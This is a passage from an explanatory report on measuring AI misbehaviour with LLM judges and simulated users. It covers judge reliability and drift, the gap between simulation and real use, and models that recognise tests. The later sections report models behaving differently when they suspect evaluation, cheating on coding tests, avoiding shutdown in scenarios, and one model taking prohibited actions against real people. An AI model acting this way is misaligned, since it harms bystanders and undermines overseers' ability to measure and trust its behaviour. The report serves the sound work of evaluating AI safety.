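The 31% figure itself does not carry over. The models are old by late 2026 standards, and a limit of 20 tokens per answer prevented them from reasoning before choosing a label. The texts were mostly short, whereas an agent's transcript can have hundreds of steps. On the other hand, many of the hypotheses compared texts on different subjects, while A and B face the same scenarios, so their transcripts may be more alike.

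Newer models agree with people better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with three doctoral students on texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha), and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the students, which suggests that many apparent errors come from ambiguous texts or vague definitions. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions, the students' agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

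Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so ambiguity can't explain all the errors they found. Good agreement on individual texts also doesn't show whether comparisons between groups are correct, and Nakamura and colleagues' main analysis did not test those comparisons.

The most direct evidence on AI outputs concerns the wording of the judge's prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label them with 12 prompts that all contained the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Changing only surface wording, such as using "senior AI safety evaluator" instead of "seasoned content safety specialist", shifted this share by up to 20 percentage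 points.

The ranking was more stable than the rates, but models with similar rates changed places. With one judge prompt, GLM-5 gave harmful responses 7.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 5.8% of the time. With another, the figures were 15.0% and 16.8%. Much of the instability came from requests about copyright, where the average rate varied by 39.6 percentage points between prompts, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt's labels were right.

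This is compatible with the results of Baumann and colleagues, who report that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain. They measured whether detailed prompts, or prompts with examples, were reliably safer than others, and two equally detailed prompts can still give very different labels.

### Choosing the judge in advance

A developer who fixes the judge and its prompt before seeing any results cannot pick the version that makes B look best. Baumann and colleagues found that searching through combinations of judge and prompt could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. Committing in advance to GPT-4o and one prompt would reduce that to about 26%. This is the judge's own average error rate, which choosing in advance does not lower.

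The developer will need to try out some prompts first, and should use transcripts that are not in the final comparison. The developer's plan should cover the details of the judge listed earlier and what happens to answers that the software can't read. About 4.6% of the judge's answers in Zhang's study were unreadable. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) describe a debate between judges that appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 0.32. Their software had silently counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for option A, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

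A plan can also name several judges and prompts and commit the developer to reporting the results from all of them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends labelling the same texts with several models, several prompts and repeated runs of each, to show which of these causes the variation. For a comparison, the developer should report the gap between A and B under every variant, because the gap can be reliable even when the rates are not. In Zhang's data, DeepSeek V3's rate was higher than GPT-4.1's with all 12 prompts, but the difference ranged from 10 to 32 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain.

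### Does a panel of judges help?

An evaluator can take a majority vote among several judges instead of reporting each one separately. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested it with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper scored their answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators.

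The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A formula related to the design effect converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.391, adding more judges can't provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391). More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they used the correct answers.

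The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But identifying the best judge requires checking all of them against human labels. Without those labels, a panel is still a reasonable choice, since the judges' average accuracy on the first task was about 67.5%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes because their errors were correlated, but it still outperformed every member. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

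Asking the same model repeatedly improves accuracy very little. In Yang, Hou and Yang's tests, the smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Unanimous agreement among judges is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, almost none should have been. An evaluator who asks people to review only the transcripts on which judges disagree would miss all such errors.

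Disagreement is still useful for finding flaws in the definition of a behaviour, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend reading the disputed cases first. For texts that remain ambiguous under the final definition, they suggest reporting a range. If 20% of B's transcripts are clearly deceptive and another 6% could reasonably be labelled either way, B's rate would be reported as 20% to 26%.

### How a new judge moves old scores

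Every labelled rate depends on the judge's specificity and J as well as on the true rate. A replacement judge with different error rates therefore changes every model's labelled rate, even when the transcripts are the same. In *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged the same 190 conversation turns with the same prompt. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of them as complying with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements over that label, GPT-4o applied it and GPT-5.2 did not. On a chart of results over time, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would look like a large gain in safety.

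*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter, and therefore make models look worse, by having older and newer versions of three open-weight models score 348 proposals for machine-learning research. The three newer versions erred in different ways. Zhang and Yang registered their plans in advance and fixed the exact version of every model. Their judges gave graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels.

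| Replacement | What happened | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation | Adjust the scale |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Scores fell for weak proposals and rose for strong ones | Rescore everything with one version |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Do not use the new judge |

The new version of Gemma was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, with an interval that included zero, but it was much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. Even a better judge can make new results hard to compare with earlier ones, because it makes the differences between models look larger.

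Mistral's new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed its defects, so someone who checked only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. The same version could still tell good from bad in a test on computer code, and rewording the prompt partly restored its scores for the proposals.

Adjusting the scale only partly corrects for a change of version. For Qwen, it could correct the average score but accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. If a company had used the judge to select the top 30% of proposals, 37% of the selection would have differed between versions with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Some of that is random variation, but the differences were 12 to 35 percentage points larger than when one version scored the proposals twice.

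Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge before use, with about 200 calls on 48 proposals of known quality. The check tests first for scores bunched on one value, then for changes in ranking beyond the usual noise, and then for a simple shift in scores. They set the thresholds after seeing most of their results, then tried them on a later change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The check correctly detected that the new judge was stricter, but underestimated by how much. The pass/fail result changed for 12.5% of the 48 proposals, compared with 33% of a larger set. Adjusting the scale reduced the share in the larger set to 19%.

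### Is a newer judge a better one?

Yang and colleagues compared successive judges in two series of models, using four sets of human judgements. One series was Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the other was four releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. On three of the sets, the judge chose the better of two answers, which allowed 18 comparisons between neighbouring models within each series.

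Only two of the 18 showed a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. On a set of deliberately misleading examples, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release differed from its predecessor by more than 2.2 percentage points. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did slightly worse than the smallest one on two of the four sets. Stronger judges were less affected by the order of the answers, but MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

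The MiniMax releases may not be interchangeable despite these results. The test compares the number of answers that only the new judge gets right with the number that only the old judge gets right. If both numbers are 50, accuracy is unchanged although 100 labels have flipped, and those flips could change a comparison between A and B.

### Splitting an apparent improvement

Suppose the developer labelled A's 1,000 transcripts with the rewritten judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and got a deception rate of 0.41. By the time B is ready, the judge's provider has withdrawn it. The replacement has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and gives B a rate of 0.24. Deception seems to have fallen by 17 percentage points.

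The developer still has A's transcripts and gives them to the new judge, which labels 31% of them as deceptive. The apparent improvement then splits in two:

Change of judge, on A's transcripts: 0.41 − 0.31 = 0.10

Change of model, under the new judge: 0.31 − 0.24 = 0.07

More than half of the apparent improvement came from the judge. The remaining 0.07 is J times the true gap of 0.10, as before.

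Relabelling a sample of the archive may be enough to measure the effect of changing judges. If the two judges make their mistakes independently, relabelling all 1,000 transcripts measures this effect to within about 0.03, and relabelling a random 200 to within about 0.07.

The split can depend on which transcripts the developer relabels. If the new judge had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, its J would be 0.80, and it would give A a rate of 0.34 and B a rate of 0.26. The change of judge would then account for 0.07 if measured on A's transcripts, or 0.08 if measured on B's, which would require the old judge to still be available. The gap between these two estimates is small here, but it grows as the judges' J values or the models' true rates move further apart.

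After relabelling, the new judge's error rates may still differ between the two versions, so the 0.07 may be wrong too. Human labels on a random sample from each version would solve both problems, because the developer could use PPI++ to correct the rates and then compare A's under the old judge with B's under the new one.

### When nobody announces the change

The developer in this example knew that the judge had changed, but a company that hosts a model can also alter it without notice. A team that monitors a product with a judge may then see scores fall and not know whether the product or the judge caused the drop. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing *anchors*, old items with fixed human labels, into the items being judged. The product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on them changes, the judge must have changed.

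The method works like a series of bets. For each quality that the judge scores, it begins with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake after every anchor by:

1 + λ × (usual gap − new gap)

The method sets λ, the size of the bet, from earlier anchors, and runs a second bet with the sign reversed to detect movement in the other direction. If the judge has not changed, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five qualities and two directions, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new anchor, gave a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

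A separate monitor checks for a fall in the product's scores. If the anchors trigger an alarm before this monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards, the method attributes the fall to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the fall to the product.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 assistant answers in which something changed after the first 300. The method used 200 anchors and scored one after every five answers. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 streams, typically about 500 answers later. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test of attribution because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores.

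A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the product's scores. The method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams when it waited up to 300 more items for the anchors to raise an alarm. In half of those streams, the product had also got worse. The method counts "judge" as the right answer in such cases, so a real decline could go unreported until someone has resolved the problem with the judge.

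The method's performance depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors, scored once every 20 answers, it detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 4 of 60 streams. In a separate test with a large artificial drop in the judge's scores, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60. The method also tracks the average gap, so it would miss a change that made a judge stricter on some answers and equally more lenient on others. Gemma's scoring changed in nearly this way.

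### Keeping results comparable

These studies suggest four ways to keep a series of results comparable when judges change.

| Method | What it provides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the judge | The same judge for every model | The provider changes or withdraws it, or its errors differ on newer models |
| Relabel the archive | Old and new models under one judge | The new judge may be wrong, or treat the models differently |
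| Run both judges for a while | The difference between the judges on current transcripts | The old judge must still exist, and the difference may not hold for later models |
| Keep human-labelled anchors | A measure of how far the judge has moved from human labels | The anchors may be too few, unrepresentative or out of date |

The simplest option is to pin the judge to one version, but with a hosted model the developer depends on the provider. *OLAF* (2025), a proposed framework for labelling in software research, warns that updates can change a model's behaviour under the same identifier, and Fang and colleagues note that older versions can be difficult to recover. Storing the weights of an open model avoids both problems, but the judge can still become outdated, because a judge that could recognise A's lies may miss the subtler lies of a later version of A.

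An overlap period reveals differences between the judges on current transcripts, but it may tempt evaluators to subtract a fixed amount from every later score. In the example above, where the new judge had a J of 0.80, the judges differed by 0.07 for A and 0.08 for B, so no single adjustment is right for both.

Of the four, only anchors compare the judge with people, and the developer's 200 human-labelled transcripts could serve as a first set. They should include ordinary transcripts as well as clear-cut ones. Zhang and Yang picked or built half of their anchors to be clearly sound or clearly flawed, and Gemma's new version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider set. The developer should avoid using the anchors to improve the new judge's prompt, since the judge would then do better on them than on other transcripts. Li adds that anchors need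 new human labels if the standard changes, for instance if the developer decides that a vague answer about a failed backup now counts as deception.

The methods work best together. The developer can pin the judge for as long as possible, run the old and new judges side by side before the old one becomes unavailable, then relabel the archive with the new judge and check that judge against the anchors. Each new version of the target still needs some human labels, because anchors from versions A and B don't show how the judge errs on version C.

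## Do scripted runs show what would happen with real people?

With perfect labels, the developer would find that A deceives in 30% of the scripted runs and B in 20%. But a language model played the business owner in every run. If real owners behave differently, or if the target behaves differently because it recognises a test, these rates may not hold in real conversations, even though every label is correct.

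One such error, the wrong mix of users, is easy to correct. In the earlier example, half the owners were rushed and half were patient. If only a fifth of real owners are rushed, A's rate is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.18, and B's is 0.2 × 0.38 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.09. The developer can recalculate the rates this way if someone has measured what share of real owners are rushed. But this doesn't help if the simulated rushed owners don't talk like real ones.

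### Replacing the simulated customer with a person

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated user with real people. Both used τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles customers' requests to change orders or flights. Software checks whether the agent left the database in the right state, so errors by a judge can't explain the results.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That difference of nearly 9 percentage points is almost as large as the gap between A and B.

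The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five attempts had succeeded with a simulated customer. This selection made the simulated success rate 50%. The rate with US participants was 45.2%, and the difference was small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded 39.0% of the time.

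Chance explains some of the first error. A task that failed all five runs has usually failed partly by chance, and would succeed more often in new runs even with the same simulated customer. If all true success rates were equally common, such tasks would succeed in about 14% of new runs, and tasks with three successes in five would succeed in about 57%. Chance could account for nearly half of the error on the hardest tasks, but very little of the error on the moderate ones.

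The simulated customers also represented some groups better than others. The table gives results for participants aged 18 to 34. The last column is the average gap between simulated and human success rates across the difficulty levels.

| Participants | Success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
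| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The agent's success rate differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between speakers of the two US dialects but not between countries. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Testing with a single simulated customer would have missed this difference, which matters when deciding whether the agent is ready for the public.

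*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. In it, 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

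The simulators made the agent's job easier by being too cooperative. They tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, whereas a real customer might only ask for help with a return. They also seldom pushed back when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-playing instructions.

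Simulated users were also too positive when they rated the conversation afterwards. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality, though it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. A developer who asked the simulated owner whether the assistant had been helpful would probably get too positive an answer.

A better prompt may not make a simulator more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models were not reliably more realistic either, except within the GPT series.

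Even the human results only approximate real use, because people in both studies played customers with invented orders. Someone whose own money or data is at stake may be less patient or check the answer more carefully.

### Rates or rankings?

An error that affects every model equally doesn't change their ranking. Neither study can show whether simulators' errors affect all models equally, because each measured the gap between simulated and human customers with one main agent.

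There is no general reason to expect the errors to cancel. So far, the backup example has assumed that real owners behave like simulated ones. Suppose instead that A's rate of 0.30 and B's rate of 0.20 hold only for polite owners, and that B tends to say whatever will calm an angry one:

| | Version A | Version B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite owners | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Angry owners | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
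| Half of each | 0.325 | 0.35 | −0.025 |

If every simulated owner is polite, the developer will choose B. But A deceives less often than B once more than 40% of real owners are angry. Testing both versions on the same scenarios doesn't prevent this mistake, because leaving out angry owners affects the two versions' results differently.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared a ranking of agents based on simulated users with one based on real users' reactions. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents on web apps, games and documents. A simulator then played each person with a new agent, and a judge counted how often the simulated person accepted, corrected or rejected the agent's work. The simulated ranking came from these counts.

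The researchers damaged their simulator in ten ways to find out which checks on a simulator can be trusted. One version excused the errors of a chosen agent, which shifted the agents' scores and ranks. None of the four existing sets of checks detected it. When every session came from the biased simulator, the new ranking measure separated biased sets of sessions from sound ones almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is guessing), while the best existing measure scored 0.64. Simulated users who approved broken work scored higher on some existing checks, which suggests that a simulator can sound like a real user without being useful for comparing agents.

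The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 sessions, and none did best at everything. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of maths tutoring and document writing, produced the ranking of agents closest to that of real users. Another simulator best matched how people behaved, both as a group and individually. The same model labelled the real and the simulated reactions, so its biases could make the two rankings agree more than they should.

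Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. The set can't be very small if the models are close. With rates of 0.30 and 0.20, the developer would need about 140 conversations with people per version, all labelled correctly, just to reduce the margin of error on the gap to ±0.10.

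### Targets that recognise a test

The target can also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It often relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

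A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the task. In the tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of conversations in real use. The true frequency of such suspicions lies between how often a model writes them down and how often it could recognise a test, and nobody can yet measure it directly.

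If a target model recognises that a scenario is artificial, the result can be biased in either direction. According to Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a target that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more because it expects no real harm, so the test overstates the risk. But if it thinks someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the risk.

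### Making a test look real

Anthropic changed Petri in two ways to make its tests harder to recognise. A separate model now checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. The researchers also edited the scenarios, adding concrete names and background and moving the opportunity to misbehave to a later, less conspicuous point.

On Claude models, the edits alone cut the rate at which targets said they were being tested by a median of 21.7%, the checker alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so a 47.3% cut would lower a rate of 40% to about 21%. The researchers expect unstated recognition of testing to fall too, but have no firm evidence of how much.

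For most targets, the rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging by the transcripts, some of them had missed the opportunity, which was now buried in ordinary material. Suppose A deceives in 30% of the runs in which it notices that the backup failed. If a more realistic log leads it to overlook the failure in a third of runs, the measured rate falls to 20%. A would then look as honest as B without having become more honest. The developer should therefore record whether each target saw the error message and whether it mentioned or acted on it.

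In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tools and code to copy or adapt for tests of coding agents, instead of leaving it to invent them. They measured the effect with a *realism win rate*. A judge sees one transcript from a test and one from real use, and has to pick out the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong one, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart.

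In five scenarios, the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was told to fix a program that could not pass its tests, without editing the tests. Over 50 runs, the real materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the target cheated.

This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that recognising the test may not have affected cheating much in these scenarios. But a judge could still pick out the test about two thirds of the time, and the target might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain it isn't being tested. The experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect, because with 50 runs per auditor version, the 95% margin on a difference between two rates can be as wide as ±0.20. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the target, cheating rose slightly with realism, but the uncertainty was again large.

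Realistic materials don't make an extraordinary situation look ordinary. In one scenario, the target learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With real materials, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Tests of severe misbehaviour will often need situations like this, so they may always be easier to recognise than tests of everyday mistakes.

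Real conversations can look like tests too. The judge was more suspicious of real conversations containing harmful requests than of ordinary coding sessions. About 1% of the time, two Claude models answering real harmful requests said they might be in a test. A test that never raises suspicion could therefore be less like real use than one that occasionally does.

### When newer models more often say they are being tested

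The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem when it investigated an incident from July 2026. During a security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took prohibited actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) introduces the investigation, and Järviniemi and colleagues give the technical results. They ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation and measured how often each model reached the most serious prohibited step.

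Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. However, the newer Anthropic models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves as often as Mythos 5. For recognition alone to bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs, whether or not it wrote this down. The need for such a high rate makes some real improvement more likely, but does not establish it, because GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every conventional test when asked.

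Looking only at runs without stated suspicion doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a new version C deceives in 10% of all runs, says it suspects a test in 60% of them, and never deceives in those. It then deceives in 25% of the remaining runs. If suspicion kept it from deceiving, its rate might be 25% if it never suspected a test, which is worse than B's 20%. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 10%. It could also be above 25%, if the most tempting scenarios are also the ones most likely to make it suspect a test.

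A model can also have a low rate because of practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never took the most serious step, but the reasons it gave in its reasoning were mainly practical, such as expecting the attempt to fail. A more capable version might overcome those obstacles. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, by contrast, mostly wrote that the action was harmful or outside their instructions. Models with similar rates may therefore pose quite different risks.

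GPT-6 Astra illustrates the opposite bias. It took the most serious step in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate in a real environment could be lower. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against disregarding such runs, because in the original incident Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes nothing is real is dangerous if it can come to believe this in real use.

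Asking a model what it would do cannot replace a realistic run. The researchers edited Mythos 5's notes to include more and more evidence that the person affected was real. The model increasingly said, when they asked it directly, that continuing would cause real harm, but it still carried on as often as before when they let it resume the task.

### Correcting for unrepresentative raters and outputs

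Some differences between a test and real use can be corrected statistically. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where human ratings come from the wrong mix of people or cover the wrong mix of outputs. For example, students might have rated the backup conversations, although the assistant's users will be older business owners. The method also uses a language model to rate outputs as a person of a given background would. These *persona ratings* are cheap but imperfect.

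The evaluator builds two models. One predicts human ratings from the persona ratings and other information. The other estimates how much weight each human rating needs for the sample to resemble the intended population. A standard *doubly robust* estimator combines them:

estimate = average prediction in the intended population + weighted average of (human rating − prediction) in the sample

The result is valid if either model is good enough, even if the other is not. Take version A, with half the human-labelled conversations involving rushed owners but only a fifth of those in real use. The true rates are 0.50 with rushed owners and 0.10 with patient ones, so the right answer is 0.18, while the unweighted human labels give 0.30. Suppose the predictions are too high, at 0.60 for rushed owners and 0.30 for patient ones. Their average in real use is:

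0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.36

The correct weights are 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for rushed owners and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for patient ones. The correction is therefore:

0.5 × 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.60) + 0.5 × 1.6 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.18

This brings the estimate to 0.18 despite the bad predictions. If the predictions had been right, the correction would have averaged zero with any weights, and the estimate would again have been 0.18. With the bad predictions and equal weights, the correction is only −0.15 and the estimate is 0.21.

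The weights are obvious here because there are only two kinds of owner. A real evaluator would have to estimate them from many characteristics, so it helps to have a second way to get the right answer. Guerdan and colleagues support the method with a proof and with simulations in which they controlled the quality of the personas and the bias in the sample.

Weighting can't correct for kinds of conversation that are missing from the simulation. If no simulated owner was ever angry, there are no human ratings of angry conversations to give more weight to, so the estimate for those conversations depends entirely on the predictions. The method also doesn't remove the effect of the target detecting a test, because that changes the outputs themselves.

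### Predicting rates before release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid simulated users almost entirely. They take real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next response, and a judge labels it. After release, the same judge labels the new model's real conversations, so the researchers can check how well the test predicted its behaviour.

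The developer could test the backup assistant on real conversations in which a tool failed, stopping each one where the owner asks about the failure and having B answer. The owners' words and the mix of situations would be real. But A would have written the assistant's earlier replies, and B might have replied differently. The method also regenerates only one response, so it can't show how an owner would react to B's answer.

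Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 forecasts for three of the releases, predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation makes the forecasts seem more accurate than they were, because forecasts can get a high correlation just by reflecting that some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others.

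A harder test is whether the forecasts beat the assumption that rates will stay the same as in the previous release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the observed rates. The forecasts beat this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but were no better on average. They were more useful for the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption for 8 of them. Across the releases, the forecasts predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time. In the cases where they could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

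The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, including how the tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

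Tools are therefore the main obstacle to using this method for agents. In a separate test on coding work by OpenAI's own staff, a language model simulated the tool results. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the matching code, past tool results and read-only network services, another model could no longer tell its output from real results and chose correctly about half the time.

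These forecasts seem to be little affected by models recognizing that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 showed signs of this recognition at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, far closer than in conventional tests. Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using WildChat instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

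These comparisons all use labelled rates, not true rates. The same judge labelled the responses from before and after release, so if it always misses a certain kind of deception, that kind would be missing from both sets of labels and the forecast would still look accurate.

### What observation in the field misses

Observed rates are the best available check on a scripted evaluation, but they also have gaps. OpenAI's data left out business customers, programmers using its models through their own software, conversations with attached files, and people who had not agreed to the use of their data. The most concerning failures may occur in the conversations that were left out.

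Scripted runs can also miss rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

Scripted runs are more efficient for studying rare situations because every run can include one. Suppose a tool fails and the owner asks about it in one of every 500 real conversations. If version A deceives the owner in 30% of those cases and version B in 20%, A would deceive 60 times per 100,000 conversations and B 40 times. For the margin of error on the difference to be as small as the difference itself, the developer would need about 96,000 real conversations with each version, compared with about 140 scripted runs with each. But the developer can only learn from field data how often the situation occurs, and therefore how often customers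 will meet the problem.

People may also fail to notice that something went wrong. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check counted as failures. Some of these were probably successes that the check was too strict to recognise, such as correctly refusing a request that company policy forbade. In others, the participant may have believed an agent that was wrong, just as an owner might believe a false reassurance about a backup and not report the problem until they needed the data.

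Finally, different kinds of people may use A and B, which can reverse the comparison, as it did in the earlier example when the two versions had different owners. Results can also depend on when each version is used. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's release than between releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system prompts. The developer can remove most of these differences by randomly assigning owners to A or B over the same weeks, but this exposes real customers to any problems the scripted runs missed.

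## When can automated labels be trusted over human observation?

A judge can replace only one of the two kinds of human observation described earlier, the labelling of transcripts, because labels on scripted runs don't show how often customers meet a problem. Even for labelling, "the judge is as good as people" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

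### Four claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The judge is as good as a typical rater | Several people label the same transcripts, and the judge agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other |
| The judge is better than a rater | A standard more reliable than one rater, such as planted faults, tool logs or a careful expert review |
| The judge gives a more precise estimate for the same money | The judge's error rates, the frequency of the behaviour and the price of each kind of label |
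| The judge can replace people altogether | Error rates that stay acceptable on every configuration, including future ones |

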